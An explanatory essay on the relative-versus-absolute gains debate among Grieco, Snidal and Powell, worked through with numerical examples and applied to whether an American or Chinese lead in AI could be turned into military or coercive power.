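# Relative and absolute gains: the Grieco–Snidal–Powell debate and cooperation on AI

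## Why might a state refuse a deal that would make it better off?

Absolute gains and relative gains are two measures of what a state gets from an agreement. The absolute gain is what the state gets compared with having no agreement. The relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its partner or its rivals do. Suppose a trade deal would give state A 2 units of benefit and state B 5. A's absolute gain is 2 and its relative gain is minus 3. If A cares only about the 2, it signs. If it worries enough about the minus 3, it walks away from 2 units that it could have had. (The numbers are an invented illustration; nobody in the debate used them.)

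Political scientists debated how often and why this happens, mainly between 1988 and 1993. Joseph Grieco treated concern for relative position as part of what states want, and thought it blocked much cooperation. Duncan Snidal answered that the obstacle shrinks quickly once more than two states matter. Robert Powell traced the concern to the cost of using force. They wrote about trade and security in general, but the question arises for any agreement between rivals, including one between the United States and China on artificial intelligence.

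### Anarchy and the fear of cheating

Everyone in the debate assumes anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. A state whose treaty partner cheats has no court that can make the partner comply, as a company does when a supplier breaks a contract.

Neorealism is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and relative position, which limits cooperation. Neoliberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy when repeated dealings and institutions deter cheating. Fearon also calls neoliberal institutionalism "cooperation theory" in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

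The usual model of the cheating problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, gives an example in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Defecting is better against both a cooperator (0 beats −1) and a defector (−5 beats −10), so both players defect and lose 5 each instead of 1.

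That is the result of a single round, but states usually deal with each other many times. Over three rounds, Miller points out, each player loses 15 if both always defect and only 3 if both always cooperate. That difference alone does not give either player a reason to cooperate. If both know which round is the last, both will defect in it. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so both will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

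Cooperation needs an open-ended future and a partner that retaliates. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made famous a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. With Miller's payoffs, a state that starts defecting against a tit-for-tat partner is 1 unit better off today and 4 units worse off in every later round. It therefore gains nothing overall by defecting if it values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before, which is not a demanding condition.

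Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that institutions can help states cooperate by spreading information about who is complying, making negotiation easier and making promises more credible. Keohane accepted the realists' premises about self-interested states under anarchy but tried to show that their pessimism about cooperation did not follow.

### Grieco's reply

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, agreed that states fear cheating, but thought the neoliberals had left out a second fear, that a partner will gain more. They assumed in their models that a state looks only at its own payoff. Grieco quoted one of them, Arthur Stein, acknowledging that this was a "liberal, not mercantilist" view of self-interest. Grieco argued that under anarchy a state must also consider its partner's gains, because the partner may one day use larger gains to attack it or to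 drive a harder bargain. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about not falling behind.

This problem is separate from cheating, so good inspections don't solve it. In the deal where A gains 2 units and B gains 5, B can keep every promise and A can verify this, but A still ends up 3 units further behind B.

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

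In the formula U = V − k(W − V), U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If A gains 2 and its partner gains 5, the deal is worth 2 − 3k to A. If k is zero, as neoliberal models assume, the deal is worth the full 2. If k exceeds 2/3, the value is negative and A refuses.

The formula is less strict than some of Grieco's prose. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes him as writing that a state will decline or leave an arrangement if it believes that its partners are achieving relatively greater gains, without saying how much greater. Lieshout considers a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. Under the verbal rule, the first state refuses. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout concludes that the formula is an inadequate statement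 of realism. It seems fairer to conclude that the verbal rule overstated the case, because a state that refused every deal in which its partner did slightly better would sign almost none, while the formula allows a trade-off between absolute and relative gains.

Lieshout's other objection is harder to dismiss. A state has to compare a deal with what would happen without it, which may be much worse than its position today. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. So the 2 units in the example have to be measured against what happens to A if it refuses, which may include new losses.

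Much depends on k, the state's sensitivity to gaps in gains. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, but varies a lot. It is higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an old friend, and higher when security is at stake than when prosperity is. A state in relative decline is more sensitive than a rising one. Sensitivity also increases when the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities, especially if those capabilities are useful outside the field the agreement covers.

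Grieco's predictions about cooperation contradict those of neoliberals. Neoliberals want agreements to last, because a long future deters cheating, but a state worried about gaps in gains should be wary of committing to an arrangement in which it falls a little further behind its partners every year. Neoliberals also prefer few partners, because cheating is then easier to spot and punish. Grieco expected more partners to help, because a state that loses ground to one may make it up on another. Neoliberals find an agreement more attractive when it brings benefits in several areas at once, such as industrial gains that also strengthen an army, but Grieco thought this made it more dangerous.

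### Could the partners just split the gains differently?

The 2-and-5 deal produces 7 units, and nothing so far explains why the split has to stay at 2 and 5. Suppose A's k is 1, so it values the deal at minus 1 and refuses. If B gives A a little more than a third of a unit, A values the deal above zero. B still keeps more than 4.6 units, so it should be willing to make the transfer. If both states follow Grieco's formula, an even split of 3.5 each is worth 3.5 to both of them however large k is, because there is no gap between their gains.

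Miller takes a similar approach, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. On this view, any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. Any later benefits are extra returns from that bargain. Miller's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. The agreement brought some goodwill, but India had still settled for less than it wanted. Miller concludes that the contrast between absolute and relative gains misses the point.

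When states can redistribute the gains from a deal, a concern for relative position should change the terms more often than it prevents an agreement. But some gains are hard to transfer. The state that gains more can lower a tariff or pay its partner. It cannot easily hand back the know-how its engineers picked up, or the military value of an industry the deal helped it build. Grieco's argument that states may refuse deals that favour their partners is strongest for gains of this kind, and for cases where the state that gains more cannot credibly promise to keep paying.

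### The Tokyo Round

Grieco tested his theory on trade. The Tokyo Round of 1973–1979 was the first round of negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to concentrate on non-tariff barriers, the rules and practices that keep out foreign goods without taxing them. It produced codes on customs valuation, government procurement, import licensing, technical standards, subsidies and anti-dumping duties. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco studied whether the United States and the European Community complied with the codes between 1980 and 1987, how they settled disputes, and how far they managed to develop the rules. He used previously unreported archival material and concluded that defensive positionalism explained the limits of cooperation better than neoliberal institutionalism did.

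The case was well chosen in one respect, because fear of cheating is a poor explanation for whatever went wrong. The Americans and the Europeans dealt with each other constantly, had an institution to work through and expected to go on trading indefinitely. Neoliberals expect cooperation to do well under these conditions.

The same choice creates a difficulty for Grieco. The two sides were military allies, and by his own account k should be low between allies. A government may also refuse to open its public contracts to foreign firms simply because domestic firms would lose business and complain, without considering the balance of power. Both motives produce the same refusal, so only evidence of what officials were thinking can distinguish them, which is presumably why Grieco went to the archives. Even so, a trade dispute between allies is weak evidence of how large k becomes between enemies.

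### Snidal brings in the other states

Grieco's formula includes only two states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that the relative-gains argument loses its force when there are more.

A simple way to see this is to write r for the relative-gains weight, the share of a state's concern that goes to relative rather than absolute gains. It runs from 0 to 1. Take A's relative gain to be its own gain minus the average gain of the other n − 1 states, where n is the number of states in the system. If B gains 5 and the outsiders gain nothing, that average is 5/(n − 1), and A's utility is

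(1 − r) × 2 + r × (2 − 5/(n − 1)) = 2 − 5r/(n − 1)

| Number of states (n) | A's utility | A refuses when |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 5r | r is above 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 − 2.5r | r is above 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 − 1.67r | never (r would have to exceed 1.2) |

The two-state row is Grieco's result on a different scale. His k has no upper limit, while r cannot exceed 1. The two are related by r = k/(1 + k), so his threshold of k = 2/3 is equivalent to r = 0.4.

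The number of states matters because a deal also moves both partners ahead of every state outside it. With three states, A falls 3 units behind B but moves 2 units ahead of C, so on average it falls behind by only half a unit. With four states, A falls 3 units behind B but moves 2 units ahead of each of two outsiders, which leaves it a third of a unit ahead on average. Even a state that cared only about its average relative gain would then sign. The outsiders have fallen behind both partners, so they have a reason to seek deals of their own.

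Grieco had already expected extra partners to ease the relative-gains problem. Snidal's argument is more damaging because it applies even if the additional states take no part in the cooperation, as long as they count as rivals.

Snidal granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, and that they may shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate the system.

His other claim is that concern for relative gains does most damage when the states are already in a prisoner's dilemma. Miller's payoffs can show why. Suppose two states care about relative gains with r = 0.5, so that each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Defecting against a cooperator is then better than cooperating by 5.5 units instead of 1, because the defector also benefits from its partner's loss of 10. For tit-for-tat to work, each state must now value the next round at about 73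 per cent of the present one, up from 20 per cent, and this requirement approaches 100 per cent as r approaches 1. A concern for relative gains therefore makes the cheating problem worse, even in a deal that treats both sides equally.

Suppose two states want to settle on a common technical standard, and each gets 3 if they choose the same one and nothing if they choose differently. Both would lose the same amount if either deviated, so neither would gain on the other. Neither is therefore tempted to deviate, as long as r, the weight a state puts on relative gains, is below 1.

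Snidal wrote that relative gains are "much less consequential" outside the prisoner's dilemma, and he was right not to make a stronger claim. If the common standard gave A 2 and B 5, A would be in the same position as in the original deal and would refuse whenever r is above 0.4. Cooperation can also fail in a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but defects if it expects defection. A player that defects alone gets ahead of its partner, and a high enough r makes that attractive.

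### Do all rivals count equally?

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his model and added a further proof, meant to show that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

The result in the simple version above depends mostly on averaging, which treats B as one rival among many. Suppose instead that B is the only state that could plausibly threaten A, and that A gives B a share s of its relative concern and spreads the rest over the outsiders. A's utility is then 2 − 5rs, and A refuses when r exceeds 0.4/s. If s is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.44, close to the 0.4 of a two-state world, and it stays the same however many outsiders there are. Refusal becomes impossible only when s drops below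 0.4.

This does not refute Snidal, who said himself that the case of a few central states was different. But it does mean that the number of states in his argument has to be the number of rivals a state actually worries about, which can't be proved and has to be found by studying that state.

It also matters whether outsiders share the benefit. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database, describes Snidal's model as covering two cooperators who face outsiders, and argues that his conclusions fail for public goods, which outsiders enjoy without contributing. The summary rests on a master's dissertation and gives no derivation, but the point is easy to reproduce. If every outsider gains 5 from the deal, as B does, the average gain of the others is 5 however many there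 are, so A's utility is 2 − 5r and the threshold stays at 0.4. Snidal's result depends on outsiders being left behind, which does not happen when an agreement cleans the air or removes a shared danger.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the idea that relative gains matter less when there are more states. He argued that states care about gaps in percentage terms, so 5 units matter more when a small state gains them than when a large one does. He also pointed out that new states now come from the break-up of old ones. Together, these points can cancel the effect of an extra state in reducing concern about relative gains.

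Suppose states A and B each start with 100 units of capability. A deal adds 2 per cent to A and 5 per cent to B, and A refuses when r is above 0.4. Now B splits into two halves of 50, and A makes the same deal with one of them. That half gains 5 units, or 10 per cent of its size, and the other gains nothing. The two halves' average gain is still 5 per cent, so A still refuses above 0.4, even though there are now three states. On Snidal's way of counting, the threshold would have doubled to 0.8. The threshold also stays at 0.4 if the deal shrinks along with the partner, so that A gains 1 per cent and the half-sized partner gains 5 per cent.

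Mosher claims only that concern about relative gains can, under many conditions, keep inhibiting cooperation after a state breaks up. He applies the argument to the end of the Soviet Union and, in reverse, to the merging of states in the European Union. His argument has less force when the additional rival is not a fragment of B but an existing state that has grown strong enough to matter. If that state stays outside the deal, A pulls ahead of it, as Snidal described.

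## When does a rival's larger gain become a danger?

Grieco assumed that states are sensitive to gaps in gains and represented this sensitivity as k, which neoliberals in effect set at zero. Earlier work generally attributed the dispute between the two theories to these different assumptions about states' preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained it instead by the constraints that states face.

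A theory that assumes preferences can be made to fit almost any behaviour. If a state refuses the 2-and-5 deal, a realist can infer that its k is above 2/3, and if another state signs, that its k is lower. Miller explains the problem in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or has a thousand competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it faces. If they assumed instead that monopolists were greedier people, no data on prices could prove them wrong. On Miller's reading of Powell, the debate over gains had the same problem, so evidence about what states do could not settle it.

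That is slightly unfair to Grieco, who did say when k should be high. But most of his conditions describe a dangerous partner, which suggests that a theory should start with the danger the partner poses.

James Fearon found another problem with treating relative position as a goal in itself, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). Suppose two states care only about relative position, so that r = 1. Each state's utility is its own gain minus the other's, so the two utilities always add up to zero. An arms race that takes 20 units from each state leaves both as satisfied as before. Anarchy cannot make such states jointly worse off, because there is never another outcome that both would prefer. Yet realists usually regard anarchy as a tragedy in which states end up with arms races and wars that they would all rather have avoided, which is possible only if states also care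 about absolute gains.

### Powell's model

Powell assumed that states care only about absolute gains and changed the constraints they face. In his model, two states choose how open to make their markets in each of two periods. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state defects by imposing a tariff. Because both states know the second period is the last, they can cooperate in the first only if there is a threat that a state would actually carry out in the second, such as closing its market completely when the other is doing the same.

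Powell then let the states attack each other. Even the winner suffers losses in an attack, and a state that gained more in the first period is more likely to win in the second. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page, explains that a government can spend the wealth it gets from trade on schools and parks, or on weapons.

If using force would harm the attacker so much that even a state with a clear lead would not attack, a gap in gains has no later consequences, and the states can cooperate in the way neoliberals expect. If it would do the attacker little harm, the leader may attack, and a state that foresees this will turn down terms it would otherwise have accepted. It then behaves as Grieco predicted, although it cares only about its own payoff. Powell could therefore treat many of the differences between the two theories as special cases of one model.

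### The 2-and-5 deal when B can attack

In a simplified example with invented numbers, states A and B each start with 10 units of wealth. They later face a prize worth 100, which they split equally if they stay at peace. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

Without the deal, A and B have equal odds, so neither would attack. Each ends up with 10 + 50 = 60. The deal brings A to 12 and B to 15, which gives B a 15/27 chance of winning, or 55.6 per cent. Attacking is then worth 55.56 to B, minus the cost of the attack, while peace is worth 50. B therefore attacks if the cost is below 5.56.

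If the cost of war is 6, B keeps the peace, so A signs and gets 12 + 50 = 62. If the cost is 3, B attacks after A signs, and A can expect 12 + 44.4 − 3 = 53.4. A then refuses to sign, because refusing gives it 60.

| Version of the example | B's chance of winning | B attacks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| A gains 2, B gains 5 | 55.6% | 5.56 |
| The same, with a prize of 20 | 55.6% | 1.11 |
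| The same, but each starts with 100 units | 50.7% | 0.72 |
| A gains 2.7, B gains 4.3 | 53.0% | about 3 |
| Each gains 3.5 | 50.0% | never |

The cost of force matters only relative to what the states might fight over, and the size of the deal matters too. If the states start with 100 units each, the same deal barely changes their odds of winning a war, and B would attack only if war cost almost nothing. Most trade agreements are small compared with the economies of the countries that sign them, so on this account they should cause little alarm.

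An observer using Grieco's formula would conclude that A's k was below 2/3 when it signed and above 2/3 when it refused, but A's preferences were the same both times. Powell (1994) suggested in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that Grieco's formula could be a "reduced form", an equation that summarises the result of a longer process without showing the steps. He doubted that Grieco saw it that way, because Grieco seemed to claim that any state's utility must include a term for relative gains, which A's utility in the example lacks.

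Powell also thought that the prisoner's dilemma helped hide the difference between what states want and what they choose to do. In a single round, defecting is best whatever the other player does, so knowing what players want is enough to predict how they will act. But when a state's best move depends on what it expects others to do, it can want the same things and still act differently.

Even a deal that treats both sides equally can fail when the losses from using force are low. Suppose A and B agree on 3.5 units each, but B can cheat and take 5, leaving A with 2. If the losses from fighting are too high for B to attack, B gains 1.5 by cheating, and A may be able to deter it by threatening to stop trading. If the loss from fighting is 3, B can cheat and then attack, which is worth 67.6 to B, compared with 63.5 from honest trade. B then gains 4.1 units, and if it wins, A may no longer exist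 to retaliate. Fearon argued in his 1998 article that a shift in bargaining power today can make tomorrow's retaliation ineffective, so tit-for-tat no longer protects cooperation. Miller argues that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Does the danger have to be an attack?

B may not need to fight. If force costs 3, B can expect 52.6 from an attack, so A could avoid war by conceding 52.6 of the prize and keeping 47.4. With its 12 units of wealth, A would then have 59.4, which is much better than war but still slightly worse than refusing the deal, because A would gain 2 now and give up 2.6 later. The possibility of a settlement does make A more willing to sign the deal, since it now refuses only if the cost of force is below 3.56.

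In an exchange published in 1993, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what theorists gain from different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) provides good evidence for Grieco's objection. It compares how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. American officials worried about Japan's relative gains in all three industries, and the concern shaped policy on aircraft and satellites, but not on television. Japan was an ally that depended on American protection, and nobody in Washington needed to fear that it would attack, so officials should hardly have cared about its gains if the cost of force were the whole explanation.

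The objection weakens this particular model more than it weakens Powell's method. A country that comes to dominate an industry can charge more for its products, or threaten to withhold them, without using force. A theorist could replace the odds of winning a war with the odds of controlling a market and keep the rest of the argument. A state would still care about its partner's gains because the partner might later use them against it. But the cost of force would then be much less useful for predicting when those gains become dangerous, and researchers would have to find out how gains in each industry turn into leverage.

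### Why don't the states change the split?

At an attack cost of 3, A would accept the deal if B took no more than about 4.3 of the 7 units. At that limit, A would have 62.7 and B 64.3, so both would prefer the deal to no deal. In the example, a lower attack cost narrows the range of acceptable terms but never eliminates it, because an even split is safe whatever an attack costs.

Fearon argued that the relative-gains problem can block a deal only if the states can neither promise not to exploit a lead nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. He complained that supporters of the relative-gains argument had never explained when the second condition holds. Grieco argued in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was "implausible" to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. That doesn't quite explain when the condition holds,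 because inequality did not stop the states that signed unequal deals, and we still need to know why others walk away when they could ask for better terms.

Uncertainty is one possible reason to refuse a deal. Suppose both states know that one of them will gain 5 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to gain more. If war costs 3, the state that gains 5 attacks. Each state therefore has an even chance of ending up with 67.6 or 53.4, an average of 60.5. This is slightly better than the 60 it gets without a deal, but a cautious government might well prefer the certain 60. Fearon allowed for this case, in which states are averse to risk and cannot tell who will gain more.

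A rival's larger gain can also be dangerous when the thing being divided is itself a source of power. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, with today's border setting the military odds in the next round. A state that gives up a strategic hill to settle one dispute is in a weaker position for the next. Money can compensate it for the lost land, but the other side keeps the military advantage of holding the hill.

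States may also fail to agree on who should get the better terms. In Fearon's 1998 model, states first hold out against each other over which deal to adopt, then have to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long future helps with enforcement, as neoliberals say, but it also makes good terms worth more and so encourages both sides to hold out.

Suppose a deal would produce 7 units a year, and states A and B must settle who gets 4 and who gets 3. A state that holds out loses the 3 units a year it could have had by giving in, but if it wins, it gets 1 extra unit every year from then on. Fearon's formula gives an average standoff of about 1.7 years if both states discount future gains by 10 per cent a year, and about 3.3 years if they discount them by 5 per cent. Fearon thought this kind of hard bargaining might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the earlier theory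 did.

This obstacle is separate from concern about relative gains, since neither state fears what the other will do with its extra unit. The two can look alike from outside because a government holding out for better terms has good reason to talk about national security.

### Arming instead of refusing

Besides simply signing or refusing, A could sign and spend part of its gains on defence. If B puts a tenth of its 5 units into weapons, A can match this with half a unit of its own 2 and still be 1.5 units better off than without the deal. Matching B's weapons would take more than A's entire gain only if B put more than 40 per cent of its gains into them.

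James Morrow modelled this choice in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997). He found that a state that gains less from trade can usually use its own gains to offset its rival's extra military spending, so fear of the rival's gains should block trade only under narrow conditions. This result holds even with few states and weak institutions, provided the state can see its rival's build-up and respond before the rival can use it.

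In Fearon's 2018 model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Fearon asked when they could keep the peace by arming enough to deter each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends the model to cover wars as well. Each state has one unit of resources per period, from which it pays for its arms. In peace, the two states divide the disputed issues equally and keep paying for arms forever. In war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army.

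That last saving makes a heavily armed peace unstable. Suppose, using values invented to illustrate the paper's formulas, that each period is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before. The issues in dispute are worth 0.2 per period, the loser's territory 0.5, and the war reduces the winner's payoff by 0.3 per period. If arms take a tenth of each state's resources, attacking is worthwhile only with a better than 73 per cent chance of winning. If they take three tenths, 58 per cent is enough. Arming can solve A's problem with the 2-and-5 deal, but heavy arming makes attacking more attractive.

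Bressler and colleagues then varied the offence-defence balance, meaning the factors other than the quantity of arms that help an attacker or a defender, such as technology, doctrine and geography. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter attack. As offence gets easier, deterrence costs more, and eventually peace breaks down. Surprisingly, making offence easier still can leave states better off. Wars become shorter and more decisive, and states spend less on them, because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. States are worst off between these extremes, where they pay for large armies and any war is long.

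The authors advise caution, since governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Germany did over the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq over Iran in 1980. Averaging the two states' welfare is also a problem because one of them no longer exists.

Offensive advantage also changes which deals are dangerous. Suppose that attacking adds five percentage points to a state's chance of winning in the original example. After the 2-and-5 deal, B will attack if the cost is below 10.56, almost double the earlier figure. But if the cost is below 5, each state would want to attack even without a deal. A can therefore keep the peace by refusing B's terms only if the cost is between 5 and 10.56.

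### Trade with allies and enemies

If states worry about relative gains because they fear attack, they should trade more freely with allies than with likely enemies. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on trade between major powers over eighty years from 1905. They reasoned that trade frees resources for military use, so a state is safer trading with an ally than with an adversary. Allies did trade more with each other, and the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several.

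Both findings fit Powell's and Snidal's arguments well, but they don't establish governments' motives. Governments that form alliances often already have similar politics and commercial ties, so some of the extra trade would probably have happened without the alliance. The study also compares how much states trade, so it can't show whether a government rejected a profitable deal because of its partner's share.

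Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examines two harder cases, British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before Pearl Harbor. In both, trade continued despite a growing threat of war. This counts against the view that security fears cut off commerce between rivals. It is easier to reconcile with Powell's argument, because ordinary trade may have changed each side's chances in a war too little to be worth giving up, and with Snidal's, because Britain and the United States each had several great powers to consider.

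The American restrictions on Japan started with goods of direct military use. Washington limited exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal in 1940 and cut off oil in the summer of 1941. Japan was by then at war in China and could use these imports almost immediately, which left the United States little time to offset them by arming.

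## Could a lead in AI be turned into force?

How a state would turn better AI into military strength is less obvious than how Japan would use American oil, although people who want their country to win an AI race often assume that it could. On Powell's account, a gap matters because the leader may later use force, so the argument for winning the race must assume that the lead would last long enough to matter, that it would give the leader military or coercive power, and that the leader would lose little by using that power.

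### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one capability index. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed the frontier in 2026 vary with the test. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. AISI, its British counterpart, tested hacking skills and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

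Other analysts compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent between US and Chinese models in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The trend may not continue. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

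AI models can be close in average ability but far apart in a skill that matters for security. In July 2026 the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and the institutes measured how far they got. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

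Even so, no capability stays exclusive for long. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI found that the best of these "open-weight" models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Open weights therefore shorten a leader's advantage over every other country, including its main rival.

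They do not supply the chips to run the model on, and the American lead in chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that comparing models leaves out the advantage of owning more and better chips.

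AI could also widen a lead by doing AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and that the resulting advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, seven months later, the leader has made 70 months of progress at the old speed, so the follower is nearly six years behind in ability. This assumes that the speed-up lasts and that the follower learns nothing from the leader's published or stolen work. Hendrycks and colleagues are also describing fully autonomous research, which they distinguish from AI-assisted research by people. Still, the example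 shows why a short lag in the past is poor evidence that a future lead would be harmless.

### What could the leader do with it?

The best evidence of military usefulness comes from hacking tests. UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Of the two best American models, one completed all 32 steps in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. But the institutes gave the models initial access to the network and made sure that the attack could be completed. The network had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

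AI can already break into small, badly defended networks by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues forecast a much greater capability, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Whether that forecast comes true depends on how well the other side uses AI to find and repair its own weaknesses.

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon considered what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would add to military power. AGI is AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, and Fearon meant his argument to cover superintelligence too. He argued that if both sides can penetrate each other's military systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which makes starting one less attractive. A state that could disable its enemy's communications while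 keeping its own secure would have a real advantage, at least for a while, but Fearon did not know whether this was realistic.

In conventional war, new technology has already helped the states that adopted it early. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Fearon thought that AI-assisted targeting could similarly help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guessed that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommended that the US military use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resilience against cyberattack, all of which a defender can use too.

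Economic growth is the slowest route to military power and possibly the most important. In the earlier example, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' wealth. If AI doubles B's wealth from 10 to 20 while A stays at 10, B's chance of winning rises to 67 per cent, and B would attack if war cost less than 16.7, three times the threshold after the 2-and-5 deal. AI has not yet given any state an advantage like this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and armies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

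Whether a state can turn a lead in AI into force depends on how long the lead lasts and how long it takes to use. A state could use a new hacking tool within weeks because it is software, but drones need factories, and soldiers have to learn to fight with them. If a rival is only seven months behind, it will probably have similar AI before the leader has re-equipped its army. A lead in conventional forces therefore depends more on industry and computing power than on having the best model this year.

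### The cost of attacking a nuclear state

Even a large military advantage is of little use if the other side can destroy the attacker's cities. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker normally had to defeat a country's army to threaten its people. A nuclear state can lose every battle and still retaliate, which is why Fearon expected AGI to give its owner little leverage over such a state on matters that state considers vital. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

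In the example, the threat of nuclear retaliation could deter B even from a war it was certain to win. Suppose victory would give B the whole prize of 100, while peace would give it 50. If retaliation would reduce B's payoff by 1,000, B should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 5 per cent. Suppose also that A has 100 nuclear weapons and that B's first strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The strike would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To get the risk that any survive below 5 per cent, B would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon.

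Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help find submarines and mobile missile launchers. It could also improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

Fearon answered that a nuclear state has many ways to respond. It can deploy decoys, move its launchers at random, or put submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. An attacker would also have to trust a plan with thousands of steps that it could never fully rehearse.

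An attack on the systems that carry launch orders is more worrying, because it could disable many weapons at once, so the arithmetic above would not apply. Fearon thought states could protect these systems by isolating them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. He also pointed out that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered.

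This seems convincing if a state sees the danger coming, but less so if AI improves so quickly that an attacker finds a weakness before the target can build more submarines or decoys. Fearon accepted that states might respond to threats to their nuclear forces with costly and dangerous arms races, and that leaders in a crisis might fear a first strike even if neither side had planned one.
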